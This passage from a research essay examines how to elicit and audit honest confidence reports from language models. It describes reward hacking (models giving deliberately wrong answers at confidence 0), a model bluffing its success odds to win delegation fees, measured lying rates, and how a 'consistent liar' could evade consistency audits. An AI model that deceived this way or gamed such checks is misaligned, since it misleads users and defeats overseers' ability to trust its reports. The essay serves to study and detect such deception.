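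All these payments require someone to find out what happened. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) proposes a rule for comparisons whose true answers are never known. It rewards a judge for agreeing with one peer and penalizes it for agreeing with another, with the peers chosen so that an honest answer is more likely to match the first. The proof that this rewards honesty assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which most of the models in Chawla and colleagues' experiment violated. If the peers were copies of one model, they would also share many mistakes and could earn the reward by agreeing on them.

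### Uniform overconfidence

Suppose a model that assigns probability p to a claim states g(p) instead, where g is any strictly increasing function. Then g(p_A) > g(p_B) exactly when p_A > p_B, so the distortion leaves every comparison unchanged. For example, the function 1 − (1 − p)² inflates beliefs of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 to 0.51, 0.84 and 0.99 but keeps them in the same order.

Uniform overconfidence doesn't change which answer a model ranks higher, so it doesn't affect comparisons, and comparisons can't reveal it. A strictly increasing distortion also preserves the order of numerical confidences, so someone who only wants a ranking can get the same one by sorting the inflated numbers. Comparisons have an advantage when the distortion creates ties, as when a model gives 0.99 to every answer. A forced choice then makes the model rank one answer above the other, though its choice may not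 be informative.

Comparing a model's answers with reference events, and not just with each other, makes overall overconfidence detectable but also gives the model a way to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose a model claims that its answer is more likely to be correct than a ball drawn from an urn with 70 red balls in 100 is to be red. If the model has only a 60% chance of being right, we can detect the overconfidence by checking many such claims. But a model can also look more confident than it is by ranking all its answers above the urns.

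### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

For a fixed event, a model gets its best expected quadratic score by reporting the probability it believes. But when the event is "my answer is correct", the model can change that probability by changing its answer. If it gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0, it gets a perfect score. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model that always does this is perfectly calibrated but useless.

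*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can produce this behavior. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on questions with source passages. They removed two passages at random, so some questions lacked information needed to answer them. The rewards combined one point for a correct answer with k times the quadratic score for the stated confidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

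| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness plus quadratic score, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness plus quadratic score, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Quadratic score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reward with k = 1, which comes from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), preserved accuracy, while k = 2 cut it by more than half on the hard questions. If a model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this equals p², which always rises with p. With k = 2 it is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0, which has an expected reward of 0. Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

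An incentive to cheat doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to cheat during training. With k = 2, accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another, even though the model solved only about a third of the hardest problems in the second set.

Rewards for good comparisons can also be gamed. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of answering one question correctly and a 0.8 chance on another, independently, and always says it is surer of the first. If we score only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, as AUROC does, the model picks the right answer 69% of the time. If it deliberately fails the second question, its score rises to 100%. A reward based on AUROC therefore encourages the model to answer some questions wrong on purpose.

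Paying one unit when the picked answer is correct avoids this problem. The other answer doesn't affect the payment, so the model gains nothing by ruining it or by getting it right. Adding one unit for each correct answer gives the model a reason to get both right. With the same two questions, it then expects 2 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.6 if it tries on both and 1.8 if it fails the second on purpose.

Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, study when a researcher can pay human subjects for honest beliefs about their own choices without changing those choices. On a test that pays for each correct answer, the researcher can do this when asking for the expected difference between the scores on two parts of the test, but not when asking for the chance that the total score exceeds some cutoff. The subjects state a number rather than a comparison, but the result about differences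 suggests that it is reasonable to pay for comparisons between a subject's own answers.

Other training methods reward the order of a model's stated numbers. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes the model unless the better of two attempts at a prompt gets higher confidence by a set margin. The ranking penalty doesn't constrain the overall level of confidence, so with a margin of 0.2, confidences of 0.99 and 0.79 satisfy it as well as 0.40 and 0.20 do. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) starts from the error rate among the most confident answers, and notes that this measure by itself doesn't reward the model for separating right from wrong answers by more than a tiny amount. Developers who train on order therefore need another way to keep the numbers calibrated.

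### A model with a stake in the report

A model may also benefit from stating higher confidence if people use confident answers more. Suppose it receives the quadratic score plus b times its stated confidence. If it believes its answer is correct with probability p, its best report is p + b/2, so with b = 0.2 it states 0.70 when it believes 0.60. In a comparison, the model has to rank one of the two answers higher, so a benefit that is the same for every answer gives it no reason to misreport which one it is more confident in.

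When the model benefits from giving a particular answer, comparisons rewarded for accuracy are harder to game than numbers. If it gains 0.10 from putting B above A, it will misreport a comparison whenever A's probability exceeds B's by less than 0.10. If it instead reports two numbers with quadratic scores, reversing their order can lower its expected score by as little as d²/2, where d is the difference in probability, so it will reverse the order for any difference up to about 0.45. This protection depends on the reward, and most people who use a model don't reward it for accuracy. Without that reward, any benefit is enough to make the model misreport.

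The rewards can also fail if the model can influence the events. Suppose a coding model predicts which of two bugs will be fixed first while it is working on both. The reward for comparisons gives it a reason to pick one and neglect the other. The quadratic score has a similar effect, because its expected value is highest when the model can make an event certain to happen or certain not to.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested how a model reports its confidence when it has a stake in the user's decision. The model plays an agent that earns a fee of 0.10 whenever a user delegates a task to it. A user who delegates gains 1 if the agent succeeds, and one who does the task herself has a net gain of 0.50. The agent's chance of success on each task is either 85% or 15%. Only the agent knows which, and it reports one of the two figures. The user wants to delegate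 only the 85% tasks, and she learns whether the agent succeeded only if she delegates.

The game has two rounds, so a failed bluff can damage the agent's reputation. Even so, Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would blame each failure on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without losing her trust.

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and on 98% of those it would probably complete. These reports separate the two kinds of task with an AUROC of 0.71, whereas honest reports would reach 1. The researchers calculate that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the gain she would get from delegating to an honest agent.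 Even a user who knew how often the agent bluffs could not avoid most of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

The prompt told the model that it was a "strategic" agent whose report needn't match the truth, and instructed it to maximize its payoff. The experiment therefore shows what the model does when dishonesty is an accepted part of the game, and the rate of bluffing without those instructions could be very different. It also depended on how the researchers asked:

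| What the prompt added | Likely failures reported as likely successes |
|---|---|
| The chance of success is private, and the report needn't match it | 86% |
| The user is rational | 83% |
| The same, and the model must also predict whether the user will delegate | 71% |
| The report affects the next round, and the model must consider both rounds | 62% |
| The model must write down its expected payoff in each round for each report | 56% |

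The main result, in the last row, comes from the prompt with the least bluffing. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also found that how an incentive is presented matters. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each possible report, models almost always chose the report with the highest payoff, honest or not. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rules, they were much less likely to choose the honest report, even when it had the highest expected payoff. That experiment concerned models' explanations of their decisions, not their confidence.

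Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on real multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question once in an ordinary prompt and once inside the game, each time estimating its chance of being right as a number between 0 and 1. Its average confidence was higher in the game than in the ordinary prompt (0.86 versus 0.82), but its accuracy was lower (67% versus 73%). The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers was about half as large in the game (0.139 versus 0.285), and 56% of the confidences reported there were exactly 1.0.

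So many of these reports tied at the top that they were not a uniform inflation of the ordinary ones. Sorting them can't recover the order within the tied group, so comparisons might help here. But Arghal and colleagues asked only for numbers or for one of two levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have compared its answers honestly.

A comparison removes the agent's incentive to exaggerate its chance of success only because it leaves that chance out. Suppose the user has two tasks and always delegates the one the agent says it is surer of. The agent earns 0.10 either way, so it gains nothing by lying, and an honest pick is more likely to protect its reputation. But if one task paid a higher fee, the agent would have a reason to pick that one. And if both tasks had a 15% chance of success, even an honest comparison would lead the user to delegate one of them, for an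 expected gain of 0.05 instead of the 0.50 from doing it herself.

### Outsiders who shape the material

The best evidence on outside manipulation concerns judgments of quality, and it doesn't favor comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters judge chatbot responses, either by comparing two of them or by scoring each from 1 to 7. They then had the lower-ranked response rewritten to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts, and asked the judge again. The rewritten response won in about 35% of comparisons, but the scores reversed in only about 9% of cases. Larger models weren't clearly more resistant, since Llama 3.3 70B changed its comparisons more often than the 3-billion-parameter Llama did.

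A flip may be justified, because the first judgment may have been wrong, and in an open-ended conversation a confident tone may be part of what makes a response good. Rewriting a response in a neutral way would show how many close comparisons flip after any change of wording.

Another reason for the difference is that scores often tie. When two responses followed the same formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style, the scores tied 85% to 93% of the time. The judges could also declare a tie in comparisons, but did so only 2% to 7% of the time. A small stylistic difference can therefore decide a comparison while leaving the scores equal.

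But coarse scores can't be the whole explanation. In a further test, one response in each pair followed all of its formatting instructions and the other broke at least one, a difference that software could check. Making the faulty response more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of the two largest judges' comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of their scores.

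Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found the opposite with older models and a different kind of manipulation. Adversarial text pushed scores to the maximum whatever the quality of the response, but had much less effect on comparisons. The results may differ because a comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two responses, including their style, while a score has no competing response to limit it. Whatever the explanation, neither format is safer against every kind of manipulation.

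These results may not carry over to judgments of likelihood, though the same weakness is plausible there. Fame and word associations sway models' comparisons of rivers and cities. When a model compares its own answers, an assertive tone could have a similar effect, and the model may have written one answer more assertively for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Changing the tone of one answer but not its content would test this.

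### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to give a model a reason to misreport its confidence and then measure the effect on both stated numbers and comparisons. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) comes closest, but it tests personality questionnaires. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 invented people with known personalities. In one version, the models rated 60 statements one at a time. In the other, they compared the statements in 30 pairs, choosing which one described the person better and by how much. They completed each version twice, once answering honestly and once trying to make the best possible impression.

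The instruction to impress produced a significant shift toward the socially desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and personality trait when models gave ratings, but in only 4 when they made comparisons. The comparisons also recovered the invented personalities somewhat less accurately. There were half as many replies with comparisons as with ratings, which may explain some of the lower accuracy and could have made shifts harder to detect.

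The resistance to faking depended on Okada and colleagues matching the two statements in each pair closely for desirability, so that neither made a better impression. Comparisons between a model's own answers are naturally matched in a similar way if the model's only incentive is to seem confident in general, because picking either answer serves that aim equally well. The matching fails if the model has an incentive to favor a particular answer, such as one the user hopes is true.

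To test this for confidence, an experimenter could collect a model's answers to several thousand questions with known answers, then fix them so that the model couldn't change them later. The model would judge the same answers with stated numbers and with comparisons, using the same number of calls for each method. It would do this under three conditions:

- no incentive
- a fee for every answer that a user accepts
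- a fee only for accepted answers on certain topics, chosen at random

The main measure would be how much each method's discrimination drops when an incentive is added. With 1,000 pairs, each containing one right and one wrong answer, the standard error for the comparisons would be about 0.014, small enough to detect a drop of 0.05. The prompt substantially changed the results in *The Confidence Game*, so the experimenter should also vary the wording and include prompts that state the fee without telling the model to maximize it.

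If the theory is right, the general fee should make many numbers tie near the top but leave the comparisons mostly unchanged, while the fee for certain topics should distort both. Adding urns to some of the comparisons would show whether the general fee still leaves them mostly unchanged when they also reveal how confident the model is.

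## Consistency as a check on honesty

The experiment proposed in the last section needs several thousand questions with known answers. But people most want to know whether a model is honest when they don't know the answer themselves, and then they can only compare its statements with one another. A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but concluding that the model is dishonest requires a further argument.

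### Honesty, accuracy and coherence

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a truthful answer as one that matches the world, and an honest answer as the one the model considers most probable. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to sun, 0.3 to rain and 0.2 to snow, "sun" is honest even if it is snowing. By extension, a numeric confidence is honest if it equals the probability the model assigns, and a comparative confidence judgment is honest if the model picks the claim it considers more probable.

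Coherence depends only on how the statements fit together. In the table, a model gives its probabilities that tomorrow will be wet and that it will be dry, and the next day it rains. "Accurate" means the statements favored rain.

| Believes (wet, dry) | States (wet, dry) | Honest | Accurate | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | yes | no | yes |
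| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | no | no | yes |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.4 | yes | yes | no |

The statements "0.1 wet, 0.9 dry" appear twice, once from a model that believes them and once from a model that doesn't. A test that uses only these statements can't distinguish the two models. In the last row, an honest model fails the check because its beliefs conflict. Friedl and colleagues exclude this case from their definition by assuming that a model's beliefs come from a single probabilistic picture of the world.

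In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy, using factual statements rather than confidence judgments. They gave 30 models prompts that created a reason to lie, then asked about the same facts in neutral prompts. If a model's neutral answers agreed with one another, the researchers treated them as its belief and counted a contradictory statement under pressure as a lie. Among the ten models whose rates they list, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

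This method uses consistency to find out what the model believes, then checks whether its answers change when it has a reason to lie. Its weakness is that it counts a model as honest if the model gives the same false answer with and without a reason to lie.

### Whether there is a belief to misreport

Honesty in this sense requires a model to have beliefs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual measurements would reveal credences if they existed:

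- A stated number is one random draw from several that the model could have produced.
- The share of repeated answers that agree depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less varied. Using the temperature from training removes the arbitrary choice, but nobody has explained why the spread of answers should match a credence.
- Token probabilities belong to words rather than to claims. If a model puts 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably", there is no obvious way to combine them, and rewording the question changes both.

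A forced comparison avoids part of the last problem because the model must answer "1" or "2" and can't answer "probably". But its choice can still change with the wording of the question.

Whether a comparison can be dishonest depends on what credences are. Keeling and Street contrast the behaviorist view, that credences summarize someone's choices, with the mentalist view, that they are internal states that help cause those choices. If a model's comparisons define its credences, the comparisons can't misreport them, so a comparison can be dishonest only if the model has some internal state that it could misstate.

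Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide evidence of such a state. They gave models difficult four-option factual questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, measured from token probabilities, predicted whether it would abstain in the second much better than the difficulty of the question did.

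The researchers then changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They calculated the average difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, then added or subtracted it while the model responded to other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change, 66.5% with the strongest shift toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift toward high confidence.

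The model's internal activity affects abstention, but it may reflect more than confidence. The researchers chose the trials by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the activity could also reflect a general readiness to answer. They estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect, but this doesn't settle the question because they measured confidence with the same probabilities that determine whether the model abstains.

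Stated confidence and token probabilities each helped predict abstention, although they correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, internal activity just before the answer predicted each measure better than the two measures predicted each other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are "lossy readouts" of a richer internal state. A model's report of that state can therefore be inaccurate without any attempt to mislead. The internal activity also predicted correctness poorly, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

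Instead of relying on a model's reports, researchers can try to read its internal state with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activity whether a statement is true. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used probes to estimate probabilities for claims and for conditional statements ("Given x, P") in 12 models. The estimates were nearly coherent, typically needing adjustments of 0.015 to 0.062 to fit together. But a probe learns from statements that people have labelled, so it may pick up what is true, or what people generally accept, rather than what the model believes.

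Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character, so for now probes can't replace checks on what a model says.

### From contradictions to errors

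Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, adapted a method from software testing. When testers don't know a program's correct output, they can still check that related inputs give suitably related outputs. The researchers applied the method to chess engines, legal decisions and language models' forecasts. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs. In 58.8% of cases, its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any human player, sometimes gave very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image.

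Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency checks might also catch lies, on the assumption that it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth, but they didn't test this.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models for the probabilities of weather and political events, alone and in combination. One of their checks was

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

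The models' answers typically missed zero, in a pattern that psychologists had found in people. One explanation is that a judge combines limited evidence with a prior centered on 0.5, which pulls every number toward 0.5. Suppose a model believes the three terms have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, but states 0.8p + 0.1 for each probability p. It will state 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, which miss zero by 0.10. Like uniform overconfidence, this pull leaves the order unchanged. The model's numbers would therefore be inconsistent while its comparisons stayed coherent, so an audit based on comparisons would avoid this false alarm.

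*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts ten checks on a common scale by treating forecasts as prices. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q earns ln(q/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader who moves both prices to 50% loses 0.182 on the winner and gains 0.223 on the loser, and so makes 0.041 whichever party wins. The paper measures inconsistency by the largest profit a trader can guarantee, and counts a check as failed if that profit reaches 0.01.

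Forecasters with more consistency violations overall also had worse Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and how violations were measured. Correlations for individual checks varied widely. A rule for conditional probabilities reached 0.92 on one set of questions, while the negation check had a correlation of −0.36 on another. Some of the overall relationship arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

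Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by adjusting them until they passed a check. This made the forecasts more consistent on that check, but it didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

### Contradictions that survive rewording

A model may contradict itself because its answers vary with the wording, or because its judgments really conflict. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two in seven recent models. Each model answered 1,590 shared prompts that tested the law of total probability. In one example, several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt describes their track records. Separate calls ask how likely the plant is to close, how likely one source is to be careful, and how likely the plant is to close if that source is careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

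0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The left side combines the chances that the source is careful or careless with the plant's chance of closing in each case, and the right side is the direct answer. Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to estimate the noise, which can look like contradiction. If rewording shifts the gap by 0.50 on average, the mean of three wordings will typically differ from zero by about 0.29 even when the model's judgments are coherent. To estimate the persistent gap, he subtracted the square of this amount from the square of the mean gap. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the error of the direct answer.

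| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Persistent gap | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

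Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from noise, which averaging over several wordings would reduce, while Gemini's persisted. The estimates of persistent gaps are uncertain because they rest on only 83 cases, but the confidence intervals for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT exclude zero.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Potash notes that this is partly mechanical, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. If the errors on the two sides were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the rank correlation between gap and error would be about 0.37. The observed correlations run from 0.40 to 0.62, so a contradiction may show little more than that one side must be wrong. That is still useful for deciding which answers to check.

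A contradiction doesn't show which answer to reject. When the gap between the direct and combined answers was large, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, but the combined answer was usually worse for Haiku and DeepSeek. Even when the two answers nearly agreed, their average errors were 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds.

These experiments show that contradictions can reveal errors in stated probabilities. However, they relied mainly on numbers, and none of them gave a model a reason to lie. It is untested whether contradictions among comparisons also reveal errors, or whether either kind of contradiction becomes more common when a model lies.

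### An audit in three layers

A test of honesty based on comparisons could combine three kinds of check.

| Layer | What the tester compares | What a failure shows | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Comparisons with one another | At least one comparison is wrong | Answers from a single false ranking |
| Own numbers | Comparisons with the order of the stated numbers | The two formats give different answers | The same false ranking in both formats |
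| Known outcomes | Comparisons and numbers with the facts | The reports are inaccurate | Lies about other items only |

The consistency checks use coherence conditions from probability theory, such as transitivity and the conjunction rule. The tester asks each question in a separate call and takes the usual precautions against position bias and noise.

To check a model's choices against its own stated numbers, the tester uses pairs whose numbers clearly differ, because tied or rounded numbers don't imply an order. The urns described earlier can also connect the choices to the probability scale. A model that states 0.9 for a claim should rank the claim as more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 80 red balls out of 100.

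Models often fail these checks without any reason to lie, as the small models did in Lehmann and colleagues' experiment on rivers and cities. A raw failure rate is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. A better measure is how much the rate rises when the tester gives the model a reason to misreport and keeps the questions the same.

The known-outcomes layer measures discrimination and calibration against an answer key. An honest model that lacks the relevant knowledge will also fail, so the tester needs items that the model answers correctly in neutral conditions.

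### A consistent liar

Suppose a model has reviewed four software patches and puts the probability of a security flaw at 0.9 for patch 1, 0.7 for patch 2, 0.4 for patch 3 and 0.2 for patch 4. It wrote patch 1 and gains if people accept it, so it answers as if that patch's probability were 0.3. It therefore ranks the patches 2, 3, 1, 4 from most to least likely to have a flaw, whereas an honest model would rank them 1, 2, 3, 4.

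| Event comparison | Honest answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 or 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Patch 1 or 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Patch 1 or 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch 2 or 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch 2 or 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 |

Two of the six comparisons are reversed, but the answers contain no cycle. A transitivity test can't distinguish this model from an honest one, because every possible ranking passes. Four items can be ranked in 4! = 24 ways and ten in 10! = 3,628,800, so many misleading rankings would pass.

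Stricter rules don't help as long as the questions concern only these four flaws. If the flaws are independent, the false probabilities 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 define a probability function. A model that computes all its answers from that function will satisfy both transitivity and Scott's condition, and it will pass the own-numbers layer if it states 0.3 for the first patch.

Known outcomes can expose the false ranking if the model lies often enough. Suppose it states a 0.3 probability of a flaw for each of ten of its own patches when it believes the probability is 0.9. If its beliefs are well calibrated, there is a 93% chance that at least eight of the ten patches have flaws. If 0.3 were the right probability, the chance would be about 1 in 600.

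Even this shows only that the model underestimates flaws in its own work, which could be an honest mistake. To check whether it is, the tester could show the model the same patches in a new conversation without saying who wrote them. If its estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.9, that would suggest the model had recognized the flaws all along. But being told that it wrote the patches might also have changed its judgment, much as people sincerely overrate their own work.

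### What a false ranking costs

The consistent liar had an easy task because the four claims were logically unrelated. A tester can make the task harder by asking about consequences of the claim the model is lying about. Suppose that a very long input might crash the program containing the first patch, and that a crash would be strong evidence of a flaw. The table shows the honest probabilities and those reported under two ways of lying.

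| Question about patch 1 | Honest | Only the main answer false | All answers made to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a flaw? | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Will the long input crash the program? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Does it have a flaw, if the input crashes it? | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Does it have a flaw, if the input doesn't? | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Chance of a flaw implied by the last three answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

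If the model lies only in its main answer, the stated and implied values differ by 3.0 log-odds. The average gaps in Potash's experiment were 0.08 to 0.37, so this lie would stand out. Comparisons can also expose it. The honest probability that patch 1 has a flaw and the input causes a crash is 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.78, which is higher than the 0.70 for a flaw in patch 2. A model that lies only about the main claim will therefore rank "patch 1 has a flaw" below "patch 2 has a flaw", but rank "patch 1 has a flaw and the input causes a crash" above it, which violates the conjunction rule.

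To avoid the contradiction, the model has to change its other answers too. In the last column, it keeps its real view of how likely a crash is with and without a flaw, lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.30, and recalculates everything else. If the tester uses separate conversations, the model can't look back at its earlier answers, so it has to make matching changes each time. The false answers now also include a prediction that the tester can check by running the input. The model gives a crash a probability of 0.37 when it believes 0.80. One crash proves little, but the same test on many patches would reveal the pattern.

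The best argument for using consistency as a check on honesty is that each related question forces a lying model either to contradict itself or to extend the lie. The further it extends the lie, the more likely it is to give an answer that the tester can prove wrong.

The argument has several limits. A model might not need to recalculate anything if it can answer as a character who sincerely believes that the patch is safe. Language models are good at playing characters, and von Klinski and colleagues collected thousands of such responses for their tests. Small lies are also hard to detect. Stating 0.55 instead of 0.60 changes the log-odds by 0.20, which is less than the rewording noise for six of Potash's seven models but would reverse a comparison with a claim at 0.57.

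Honest answers can change between conversations too. Dies and colleagues measured how well a model's belief in a claim held up when they paired the claim with others that the model didn't reject. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more than stable beliefs of similar strength when a user repeatedly challenged them. A tester who sees an answer change under pressure therefore has to consider whether the model was unsure to begin with.

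### When the check becomes the target

Training a model to pass the audit would make the audit a weaker test of honesty. An honest model and a consistent liar get the same reward for following the rules and for matching their comparisons to their numbers, so neither layer of the audit favors honesty. Scoring against known outcomes does favor accurate reports, as does the reward for correct comparisons described in the previous section, but both apply only to items whose answers someone eventually learns.

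Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for training methods that score a model only on its behavior and treat all equally capable models alike. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, such a method may produce a model that gives the answers the evaluator would accept instead of the answers the model believes. In their example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or broken. A model can earn full reward by predicting either whether the code works or how the engineer will label it. The two strategies differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where people most need the model to be honest. If the evaluator also makes predictable mistakes during training, the most capable models will learn to reproduce them.

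The theorem shows that training may produce such a model, but not how likely this is. Honest reporting might be easier to learn. The theorem also doesn't cover training methods that use a model's internal activity, although those would need more reliable probes than the ones von Klinski and colleagues tested.

A model can also learn to pass particular checks without becoming more coherent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% passes their negation and paraphrase checks. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

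Testers can keep some consistency rules out of training and use them only for testing. Paleka and colleagues' adjustments improved results on the checks they targeted but not reliably on the others, so testing with unused rules should expose a model that has learned to satisfy only the rules it was trained on. It won't expose a model that has learned to answer every question from one false probability function, because that model's answers will also satisfy rules it has never seen. A tester would have a better chance of catching that model with forecasts that resolve soon after the audit. If the model can't tell which of its answers someone will later check, it can't safely lie in any of them. Claims that nobody will ever be able to check don't offer this protection.
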